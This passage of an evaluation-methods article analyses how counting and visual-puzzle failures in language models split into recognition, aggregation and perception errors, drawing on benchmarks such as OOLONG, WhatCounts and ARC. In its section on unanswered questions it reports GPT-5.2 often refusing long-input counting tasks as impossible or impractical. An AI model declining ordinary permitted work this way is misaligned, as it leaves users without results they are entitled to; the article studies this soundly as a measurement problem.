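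In the "bowl" case, either repair is enough. The model accepts the right number of words but the wrong set, and it loses one of them only because "bowl" comes last. The Shapley value splits the blame equally here, as it does in the "cherry" case, where both repairs are necessary. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that distinguishes the two cases. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Both errors have responsibility 1 in the "bowl" case and 1/2 in the "cherry" case. These degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used to divide 70 points, but they describe a single list better than the Shapley value does.

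The four accuracies alone cannot show how common each kind of list is. Over 200 lists, they correspond to 60, 90, 115 and 200 correct counts. At least two breakdowns fit:

| Kind of list | Without cancelling errors | With cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every condition | 60 | 50 |
| Right at first, wrong after either single repair | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, and only the recognition repair is needed | 30 | 40 |
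| Wrong, and only the aggregation repair is needed | 55 | 65 |
| Wrong, and both repairs are needed | 55 | 35 |

In the breakdown with cancelling errors, gold labels fix the answers for 40 lists and make 10 correct answers wrong, for the same net gain of 30. Evaluators should therefore record the result for each list. If a model's answers vary from run to run, evaluators also need several runs per condition, or they may mistake random variation for the effect of a repair.

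### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

Step repair predates today's chatbots. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to repair a system that wrote captions for images. A visual detector listed the words it associated with the image, a language model turned those words into 500 possible captions without access to the image, and a reranker chose the best one.

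The workers corrected each part's output on 1,000 images. They added and removed objects and activities in the detector's list, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, let the remaining parts run, and had workers judge the new captions:

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
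|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best part to improve, but repairing the reranker helped more. The separate gains of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points add up to 27.5, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The order of repairs could still matter, because interactions between them can offset one another in the total, as errors do in the fruit lists. The comparison covers only five of the eight possible combinations of repairs, too few for a Shapley division.

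Some repairs reduced caption quality. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1 per cent. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person instead. Even with every part repaired, 13.1 per cent of captions remained unsatisfactory, partly because the system's vocabulary lacked some words, such as "guitar", which no correction within the existing design could supply.

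### Replaying the failed runs of agents

Researchers now apply step repair to agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps and use tools such as web search. When a run fails, developers want to know which step to blame. In *Who&When*, a public collection of 184 failed runs, people labeled the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have led to success. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these labels and found 14 uncertain. In 9 of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error.

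Ma and colleagues therefore test suspicions by experiment. Their system uses a language model to identify a possibly faulty step, edits the plan or instruction at that point, keeps everything before it, and reruns the agents three times. On 99 attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, 17.6 per cent of the new runs succeeded. The researchers counted 16 suspicions as confirmed, 5 as partly confirmed and 21 as refuted. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the edited instruction. A failed rerun is evidence against a suspicion only if the edit took effect. One edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the same kind of edit solved three previously inconclusive cases.

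A successful repair can also mislead. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest three replacements for each step and held the step responsible if any of them led to success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. For programming tasks they ran the changed code, but for web-search tasks a language model predicted whether the changed run would have succeeded. The model suggesting replacements could see the correct final answer but was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered scores by 21 points on one set of hard search questions and made almost no difference on school mathematics. Some repairs on the search questions may therefore have worked because they brought in the answer rather than because they corrected a faulty step.

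Chance is another problem, since an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures this by rerunning a step many times with the same model and recording how often the outcome changes. Rerunning an early step also means redoing all the later ones, so an unimportant early step can look decisive. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a rerun still makes a detectable difference. For failures that need two errors together, like the one with "bowl", Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value. In a simulation where two of three steps had to go wrong, those two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step received about zero. The tests used only simulated agents with known faults, so they show that the calculation works but do not show that it finds the right step in real runs.

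Failed runs with more than one fault sufficient to cause the failure seem to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs in full, most of them from *Who&When*. In 34 of them, the model recorded a second, independent fault that also reached the final failure. The researchers didn't repair any of the faults, so these are candidate causes, not established ones. If the figure is roughly right, correcting one step at a time would leave many runs failing and could clear steps that were at fault.

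A similar problem arises when researchers assign credit to whole agents or components. If two agents do the same job, removing either changes nothing, so a method that removes one at a time gives both zero credit, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Trying every combination avoids this. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) does so by swapping the planning, reasoning, acting and reflection modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components and found that adding parts can hurt. On 100 mathematics problems, the best three components together reached 43 per cent accuracy, while all five reached only 24 per cent. Planning had a negative Shapley value, meaning it lowered accuracy on average across the combinations.

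### Are the written labels the ones the model used?

The main objection to the four-condition design is that the labels used in the aggregation repair may not be the decisions behind the model's direct answer. The captioning system passed a word list from one part to the next, and the workers could correct that list. A language model that answers "how many?" directly writes no list of labels, so the evaluator asks for them separately.

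It should be taken seriously because asking for intermediate steps can change a model's performance. When Bonagiri and colleagues required Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to record its steps in a fixed format, it scored 75.0 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 88.1 per cent when it reasoned freely. In the fruit example, suppose the model labels words more carefully when asked for labels, and a program adding up the decisions it really used would have been right on only 45 per cent of lists instead of 57.5 per cent. The Shapley shares would then be 35 points each, and aggregation would no longer look like the larger problem.

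One reply is that the four accuracies still measure what each repair achieves. If accuracy rises from 30 to 57.5 per cent when the model writes labels and a program counts them, a developer can use that arrangement without knowing how the model reached its direct answers. The objection applies to the further claim that bad counting caused 27.5 points of the original failure.

The recognition repair uses gold labels instead of the model's own, but adding them also changes the prompt. They may help simply because the model no longer has to classify and count at the same time. To separate these effects, the evaluator can add a fifth condition that prints the model's own labels beside the words, in the same format as the gold labels, and asks the model to count. If accuracy rises from 30 to 38 per cent with the model's own labels and to 45 with gold labels, only 7 of the 15 points come from the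 labels being correct. The evaluator can also mark "bus" as a fruit in some lists. A model that relies on the printed labels will include it in the count. If the model leaves it out, it is ignoring the labels and the repair never took effect.

The evaluator can also compare the written labels with the direct answers list by list. If the model made similar decisions both times, then among lists with the same number of words and fruits, its direct answers should tend to be lower where its written labels miss a fruit. If they aren't, the written labels are a poor guide to what happened in the direct answer. If they are, that is some evidence of similar decisions, but it isn't conclusive, because an unusual fruit could cause errors in both settings through different processes. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for the decisions in the model's activations while it counts,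 and change them there.

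## Counting tasks that remove the recognition step

Evaluators can sidestep the question of which labels a model really used by giving it a counting task with little or nothing to recognise. They can print the correct label beside each item, fill the list with items that all count, or repeat one item many times. For the fruit question, these changes leave the model with different work:

| Version of the list | What the model no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
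|---|---|---|
| "dog (not fruit), apple (fruit), cherry (fruit) ..." | Classify the words | Pick out the items labelled "fruit" and count them |
| "apple, cherry, grape ..." | Classify the words or pick any out | Tell where each item ends and count the items |
| "apple, apple, apple ..." | Classify, pick out or read different words | Keep its place among identical items and count them |

### Printing the correct labels

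Bertsch and colleagues used OOLONG, their benchmark of questions about long collections of short texts, to test the effect of printed labels. They built its synthetic part from ten existing datasets, two for development and eight for testing. Each dataset sorts texts into two to ten categories, such as spam and ordinary text messages, or news topics. For each input, they drew a random mix of categories so that a model could not rely on the usual proportions, and they gave every text a date and a user number. The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length.

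In the standard version, the texts have no labels, so the model has to classify them itself to determine how many messages are spam, which label is most common among certain users, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date.

The filter described earlier discarded texts that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick misclassified, which removed at most 0.635 per cent of any dataset. Many of the discarded texts had the wrong label in the original data, such as a complaint about an app that kept closing, which was marked as a positive review. The filter is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because it left texts in OOLONG that only one of the two models misclassified. A model may still mislabel some of those texts.

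Numerical answers earn partial credit. The score is 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error, so an answer that is off by 1 scores 0.75, one off by 2 scores 0.56, and one off by 10 scores 0.06, however large the correct number is. All other answers, such as labels or dates, must match exactly.

Printing the correct label beside every text raised the scores of four models by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs, even though a model should mislabel more texts as the input grows. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, did not gain more than GPT-5, so better labelling doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5 averages 70.8 on the standard version and GPT-5-nano averages 50.7.

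A small gain from correct labels can understate a model's labelling errors, because a model that counts badly can't make much use of correct labels. Suppose a model scores 45 without labels and 56 with them, a gain near the top of the observed range. If we treat the scores as percentages of correct answers and assume that labelling and counting succeed independently, the model's own labels would be good enough for 80 per cent of the questions (45/56). With a perfect counter, bad labels would therefore lower its score by 20 points instead of 11. Bad counting would still have a larger effect, since the model scores only 56 when all the labels are correct. The conclusion that labelling is not the main problem therefore still holds, at least for texts as easy to classify as these.

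It is less clear that the remaining problem is aggregation. To answer a question about three users, the model has to decide which lines belong to them, even when every line is labeled. That is a recognition decision in the sense used here, and so is deciding whether one date falls before or after another. Questions about time were the hardest for the models. Bertsch and colleagues describe the bottleneck as identifying and aggregating information, which covers both steps.

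OOLONG also has a part based on transcripts of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many spells the players cast. The researchers gave the models background knowledge, such as a list of spells and their levels. With this help, GPT-5 gained 3.5 points on single episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6. This is a weaker test than printing labels, because the models still had to find each spell or dice roll in hours of conversation, where players joke, correct themselves and sometimes take back a move.

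Another way to test the diagnosis is to do the counting outside the model. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, attached a running tally to a Qwen and a Gemma model without changing their weights. An extractor picks out the relevant records as the model reads, a small external data structure keeps the totals, and the model receives the result in its input. On 1,200 OOLONG tasks, accuracy was 91.1 per cent with Qwen and 99.3 per cent with Gemma. These figures measure the extractor, tally and model together, so they cannot show how well either model labels texts by itself.

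### Questions the model never answers

OOLONG scores fall steeply as the inputs grow, but not always because the models label or count badly:

| Model | Score at 8,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.2 often refuses the task as impossible or impractical, so it attempted only 32 per cent of the questions at 256,000 tokens, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent. GPT-5.2 answered about 17 per cent of all questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37 per cent. If GPT-5.2 had attempted as many as GPT-5 and kept its accuracy of 52.8 per cent on attempted questions, it would have reached about 44 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, since GPT-5.2 may have attempted the easier questions.

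Other models reach the service's limit on output, which includes written reasoning, before they answer. With 256,000-token inputs, this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 64 per cent of the questions and to Gemini 3 Pro on 45 per cent. With 512,000-token inputs, Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit on only 11.8 per cent, and its score rose slightly. Bertsch and colleagues found no explanation for this. Doubling the input length doesn't make a model better at counting, so part of the score at 256,000 tokens must reflect the output limit.

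DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning texts, 56.3 per cent gave no answer and 75.7 per cent broke off mid-sentence. The model tends to label every text in turn before working out which ones the question is about, and it runs out of space before it gets to that step. In 26.6 per cent of the sample, the text included discussion of whether the task was feasible. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero for a similar reason, while the version without long reasoning averaged 40.7.

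These unanswered questions are neither recognition errors nor aggregation errors. DeepSeek-R1 may have labelled every text correctly until it stopped, and it never began to count. The remedy would be a higher output limit or a shorter method. Unanswered questions also complicate the test with printed labels. A model given the labels needs less space because it doesn't have to write them out, so it may finish more often. Some of the gain from the labels could come from that. An evaluator can check by reporting the share of questions answered, and the accuracy on those, with and without labels.

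### Lists in which every item counts

If every item in a list belongs to the category being counted, the model has nothing to classify or select. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) describes WhatCounts, a benchmark built from such lists. Each list contains only one kind of item: street addresses, chemical names, cities, full names of people, phone numbers or emojis. The items are separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates, and the model has to say how many there are. For each kind of item, the researchers used 20 lists in each of four length ranges, with 7 to 17 items in the shortest range and 550 to 650 in the longest.

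They define a model's semantic gap as its accuracy on the kind of item it counts best minus its accuracy on the kind it counts worst. A procedure that really counted would have a gap near zero, since ten cities are as many as ten chemicals. The researchers then changed the prompt to see whether the gap came from trouble in separating the items. In one version they told the model which character separated them, and in another they put each item between XML tags, markers that show where an element begins and ends:

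| Model | Plain list | Separator named | Each item in tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.412 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.137 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

Clearer boundaries made almost no difference for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and their gaps are too large to be chance. The smaller gaps might be due to chance. If a model had the same 50 per cent accuracy for all six kinds, samples of 80 lists each would still produce an average gap of about 0.14, or less if the model always got short lists right and long ones wrong. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are no larger than that, so the changes in their rows may mean nothing.

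Ríos-García and colleagues also found that models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps, which they interpret as greater fragility in better models. Four models are weak evidence for this. Some rise with accuracy would also be expected because a model that fails on nearly everything can't have a large gap.

To test recognition directly, the researchers asked the models to return each list with tags around every item. Most models were much better at this than at counting the same lists, which suggests that they could tell the items apart. The exception was o3, the model with the largest gap, so the test does not rule out recognition errors for o3. However, supplying the tags left o3's gap unchanged, which suggests that recognition was not the cause. Tagging 600 items also requires a very long and exact copy, so a model could fail at it even if it can recognize where each item ends.

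Items of different kinds also differ in length. A chemical name averages about 41 tokens and an emoji fewer than 3. The researchers therefore made lists with roughly equal numbers of tokens. Every model still had a gap above 0.25, and the gap grew for all but o3. This rules out the number of tokens as the whole explanation, but the lists now differ in how many items they contain. Ignoring separators, 1,000 tokens hold about 24 chemical names or 350 emojis. Because 24 items should be much easier to count, these lists should produce a gap even in a model that counts every kind of item equally well.

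Finally, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each item, which spoils its meaning but leaves the number of items unchanged. Accuracy changed substantially, most of all for the strongest model. When the prompt also named the separator, accuracy on the shuffled lists was close to that on the normal ones. Shuffling damaged the meaning equally in both cases, so the drop without a named separator probably came from the lists no longer looking like lists of cities or names, not from an effect of meaning on counting. The researchers suggest that the models respond to the distribution of tokens more than to their meaning.

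The evidence supports the finding that a model's counting accuracy depends on the kind of item, even when the boundaries are plain, but it doesn't show that meaning causes the difference. Length, spelling and tokenization vary along with meaning. Training can also shift the pattern. When the researchers tested versions of Tulu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, that had received further training on unrelated data, overall accuracy stayed close to 22 per cent. Accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20 to 30 per cent in one version, and accuracy on addresses fell from 16 to 9 per cent, though some of this may be chance because there were 20 lists per range.

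### The choice of words in an easy list

Ball and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in lists made up of two different words, which the model has to tell apart but can hardly confuse. When they replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.2 to 29.6 per cent on lists of 20 and from 61.2 to 53.6 per cent on lists of 15. There was no reliable difference on lists of 10.

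They relate this to what psychologists call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, generalising from the particular words in an experiment to words as a whole. With 500 lists per condition, the usual margin of error for an accuracy near 50 per cent is about 4 percentage points. That margin covers random variation between lists of mangoes and peaches, but not the choice of those two words. A statement such as "GPT-4 counts items in lists of 20 with 48 per cent accuracy" is therefore much less certain than the margin suggests. To support a general claim, an evaluator would have to sample the words and the wording of the question as well as the lists.

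The results for longer lists also need careful interpretation, because a model can be right without counting. If each word has an even chance of being "mango", always answering 15 is correct for 14.4 per cent of lists of 30, and always answering 20 is correct for 12.5 per cent of lists of 40. With the question before the list, GPT-4 was correct for 12.4 and 12.6 per cent respectively, which is no better than a fixed guess. With the question after the list, it was correct for 43.6 and 21.0 per cent, which is clearly better.

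### Counting identical items

When a list repeats a single symbol, the model has no words to understand and no kinds of item to tell apart. In May 2026, Dai and Fan introduced a test that uses such lists, called Stable Counting Capacity, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They gave a model sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. The test starts with 16 sequences whose lengths are within 20 per cent of a central length of 32. If the average error is below 5 per cent of the central length, the sequences get longer. After a failure, the test searches between the longest length the model passed and the shortest it failed.

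This rule lets a model pass without exact answers. Around a length of 100, it could miss by three or four every time. In a later version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, the two researchers therefore count only exact answers. They ask about every length in turn, starting from 1, and define the counting capacity as the length up to which the model is right more often than not. They measured 205 models without tools. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest 627. For ten models, they repeated the measurement five times around the point of failure:

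| Model | Counting capacity | Range in five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 370–424 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 152–159 |
| o3 | 103 | 101–103 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 101–103 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |

Newer models are not always better at counting. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count far earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol earlier than GPT-5.4. These gaps are much larger than the spread between repeated measurements, which can reach 20 to 30 per cent. Median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold across release years, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

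Accuracy typically drops sharply, from above 80 to below 20 per cent as the list grows by only about a tenth of the capacity. Independent errors at a constant rate would produce a gradual decline. For example, a model that skipped one item in a thousand would be right for 90 per cent of lists of 100 items and 74 per cent of lists of 300.

Many wrong answers are off by a round number such as 100, which may be a readout error, a slip in writing out the digits. To test this, the researchers also asked for the answer in English words or as separate digits. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numbers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. So the model probably lost the hundred before it wrote its answer, though it reasons first and may have dropped the hundred during that reasoning.

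Even in these tasks, the result depends on the symbols. One Claude model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. In an experiment with 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the symbols for 6 per cent. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39 and 30 per cent. The choice of separator is irrelevant to the count but still affects the result, which is another reason to doubt that meaning explains all of the gaps in WhatCounts.

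Repetition also makes it harder for a model to keep its place. A model working through the fruit list "apple cherry bus" can write "cherry, 2" and find its place again at "cherry". In a row of identical letters, the note "40" could refer to any of them. The researchers think this is why written reasoning helps so little. In 77 models that can run with or without it, reasoning didn't change the median capacity and used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The researchers also tested three models on tasks whose running value has a name, such as following a chain of references. These models could handle several times as many steps as they could count items. A low counting capacity is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will count fruits in writing.

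Models appear to count long runs of one symbol better than items in mixed lists, even though such runs may be unnatural input. When the researchers had six open models answer immediately how often an item occurred among others, accuracy was between 10 and 48 per cent, at counts the models could easily manage in uniform lists. Even an easy selection step made the task harder. Measurements of the models' activations would be needed to tell whether the internal tally remains intact in such cases.

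The researchers suspect that counting capacity reflects a wider ability to keep track of a long task. It correlates with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, even after controlling for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74 across 24 models). They found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it held after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They do not claim that an agent needs to count well to work for a long time.

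### Telling a model to count, or not to

A model can fail a counting task because it doesn't attempt to count. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) uses two tasks from research on how children learn numbers. In one, the model has to say how many times a letter or word appears in a string, and in the other it has to produce a given number of copies. The correct numbers ranged from 10 to 100 in steps of 10.

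The researchers gave four different instructions. They told the model to count with visible marks or numbers, gave no advice, allowed it to count only "in your mind", or forbade counting. The table shows the average error as a share of the correct number, with both tasks combined:

| Model | Count visibly | No advice | Count mentally | Do not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
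| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.38 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The instruction affected Llama most, whose average error grew from 21 to 132 per cent of the correct number. It had almost no effect on GPT-5, which reasons out of the experimenters' sight before it answers and may have counted there regardless of the instruction. Without advice, the models almost never counted visibly. Among all the responses in the production task, the researchers found one case, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

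Visible counting worked much better for producing items than for counting a given string. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write a certain number of letters or words, they made no errors in any valid response. A model that writes "1. Q, 2. Q" creates each item together with its number. To count an existing string in the same way, it first has to copy the string. GPT-4.1 once copied a row of u's with the wrong number of letters, then counted its copy correctly and answered 32, so the error was in the copying rather than the aggregation. In another case it made an aggregation error: it correctly copied 60 repetitions of "storm" in six rows of ten, but stated that there were seven rows and answered 70.

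Output limits may have lowered the models' scores here too. For strings of letters, Hou and colleagues allowed at most 256 tokens in the answer, and a numbered list of 100 letters would probably not fit. They scored invalid responses as wrong, and QwQ-32B gave the most of the five models. It also often counted correctly in its reasoning but made mistakes when copying the result into its answer, so its odd pattern in the table is weak evidence about its counting.

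### Counting with a code tool

A program can count any list without error, but the model still has to give it the right list. Ríos-García and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 a Python tool and had them submit each list together with its count. Accuracy went up, but so did the semantic gap, so the tool evidently helped more with some kinds of item than with others.

Copying errors are one likely limit on how far a tool can extend a model's counting range. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* asked two models only to copy a row of identical items into a tool call. Both did so exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make mistakes. This limit was higher than the models' counting capacity, so a tool would let them count longer rows, but not rows of any length. A tool that can read the original text directly would avoid the copying.

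A program can also make mistakes in deciding what to count. Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 thirty times for a program that counts the letters or words in a string. Only 11 of the programs could handle both kinds of string without further instructions, and 10 of those counted perfectly. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and code execution for the game transcripts in OOLONG, with up to five steps per question. With these tools, it scored 16 points lower on single transcripts than when it read them directly, and 18 points lower on pairs of transcripts. If a search returns only some of the relevant lines, the program adds up an incomplete list.

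All the models in these tests with code tools date from 2025, and newer ones may copy long lists more reliably. The WhatCounts tool test requires the model to submit the list along with the count, so an evaluator can compare both with the original and see whether the model copied the list wrongly or miscounted a correct copy.

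## Perception errors and reasoning errors in visual puzzles

Recognition is harder to separate from the next step in a visual puzzle than in a fruit list, where the evaluator knows which words the model has to recognise. The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell.

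One puzzle has a green shape in the upper left of a 5×5 grid and a block of four cells in the lower right. One cell of the block is yellow, and its position shows how far to rotate the shape. A solver has to see the shape and the block, work out what the yellow cell means, and then rotate the shape in the new grid.

Chollet designed ARC to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems, rather than how well it recalls learned facts and skills. People found the puzzles easy, but AI models did badly on them for years, so many researchers concluded that the models were weak at reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued instead that the models fail mostly because they don't see what is in the puzzle grids. They pointed out that people also find the puzzles much harder when the grids are printed as rows of digits.

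### Describing each image before reasoning

To separate the steps, Wang and colleagues had a model describe each image separately, covering the shapes and positions of the objects, any patterns and the main colours. The model never sees two images together at this stage, so its descriptions can't reveal what changed between them. A second stage then solves the puzzle using the descriptions and the original images.

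They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a smaller version of ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up, and asks whether a new combination will light it, won't, or can't be judged from the examples. Wang and colleagues extended the experiment in the version they published in July 2026, which gives these success rates:

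| Puzzles and solver | Images only | Solver's own descriptions added | Stronger model's descriptions added | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 31.54% (o1) | 52.03% |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 32.89% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 34.22% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 80% (o1) | 78% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% (GPT-4o) | 93% |

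The solvers were already old when the first version appeared. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024.

On ACRE, giving LLaVA-1.5 GPT-4o's descriptions of the images closes 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models. LLaVA-1.5 can evidently draw many of the right conclusions from good descriptions. The gain from its own descriptions is weaker evidence, because the resulting score of 34.5 per cent may be no better than chance. If ACRE counts each question separately, guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent.

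The results on Mini-ARC are less clear. GPT-4o scores almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it works from Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions, but about 20 points below o1 when it works from o1's. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1's training data included Mini-ARC puzzles, because o1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Mini-ARC but does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ARC. That is possible, but o1 would also keep its lead over GPT-4o if it were better at inferring rules.

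The experiment does not include the opposite swap, in which the weaker model describes the images and the stronger one reasons. How much it helps to improve one step depends on how well the other works, so we can't tell how much a better reasoner would have improved the results when the descriptions were poor.

### What else a description changes

Wang and colleagues attribute all of the gain from a model's own descriptions to better perception, arguing that describing images one at a time doesn't make the rule any easier to find. They also checked whether the solver simply benefits from having two kinds of input. On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o scored 62 per cent with images, 70 with descriptions and 73 with both. On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22, 32 and 34.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from the text, but the text could help for reasons other than more accurate perception.

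Models may reason better from text even when they have read an image correctly. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) tested models on 500 mathematics problems, presented as text and as pictures of the same text. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, solved 75.5 per cent from text and 70.9 per cent from pictures. When it first transcribed each picture and then worked from its own transcription, it solved 76.4 per cent. By the argument used for the puzzles, this recovery would mean that the model had been misreading the pictures, but it transcribed 96.7 per cent of them correctly.

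Lau and colleagues also report that 92 per cent of the model's wrong answers to pictures came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence of reasoning errors than it seems, because the model transcribed 97 per cent of all the problems correctly in that run, so most wrong answers would have a correct transcription anyway. Misreadings were more common among the wrong answers (11 of 144) than among the right ones (5 of 356). The recovery after transcription is better evidence, though a model may read a picture more carefully when it only has to transcribe it.

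Describing the image first may also prompt the model to work through more steps. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared text and image inputs for seven models and found that most wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images, skipping the intermediate steps. On school mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6 per cent from text, 30.7 per cent from images and 94.8 per cent when it first transcribed the image in a separate pass. The paper's analysis of more than 5,000 errors found that image input increased mistakes in calculation and format but not in concepts or reasoning.

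Transcribing the images first can also lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5 per cent on the same problems when it worked directly from the images, but only 68.2 per cent when it transcribed them first. A two-stage score therefore doesn't cleanly separate a model's reasoning from its perception.

In puzzles, the instruction to describe objects, shapes and patterns is also a hint. ARC's rules are mostly about objects, so a model that has just listed the objects has fewer rules to consider. Wang and colleagues count listing the objects as perception, since people see objects without effort. But deciding which features of a grid matter could just as well be part of inferring the rule.

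An evaluator could test these explanations by supplying different texts of about the same length. A list of every cell and its colour, with no mention of objects, adds text and computation but no hint. If it helps as much as an ordinary description, mentioning objects does not explain the improvement. The evaluator could also supply a correct description written by a program to measure how well the solver can do without errors in the description.

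Such a control is needed because the models' own descriptions contain mistakes. The description that Wang and colleagues print for the first grid of the rotation puzzle places the yellow cell in the upper right of the block, but the cell is in the lower left, and its position determines the rotation. The description also refers to "value 3" instead of a colour, and the instruction defines 0 as the background, so the describer was apparently reading digits. If so, "perception" on Mini-ARC means grouping numbers into shapes, which is quite different from seeing a picture.

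### Assigning each failure to its earliest fault

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They classified each failure by hand according to the earliest step that went wrong: perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test image or applying the rule. Of the 120 failures without descriptions, they classified 103 as perception errors.

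The earliest-fault rule is a sensible way to find where a solution first goes wrong, but it leaves out every later fault. If a model rejects "grape" and also skips "cherry" when counting, the rule counts only the recognition error. The number of reasoning errors is therefore a minimum, and it can rise when perception improves. On Mini-ARC, reasoning errors rose from 5 of 44 failures to 13 of 37 once GPT-4o had descriptions. Perception errors fell by 15, but the model solved only 7 more puzzles.

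It is more informative to ask how often reasoning fails on the puzzles with no recorded perception error. The published counts allow this calculation:

| Puzzles | Descriptions | Perception error first | Reasoning error first | Correct | Reasoning failures when no perception error was recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | None | 39 | 5 | 6 | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Mini-ARC | Own | 24 | 13 | 13 | 13 of 26 (50%) |
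| Bongard-LOGO | None | 32 | 6 | 62 | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Bongard-LOGO | Own | 13 | 14 | 73 | 14 of 87 (16%) |
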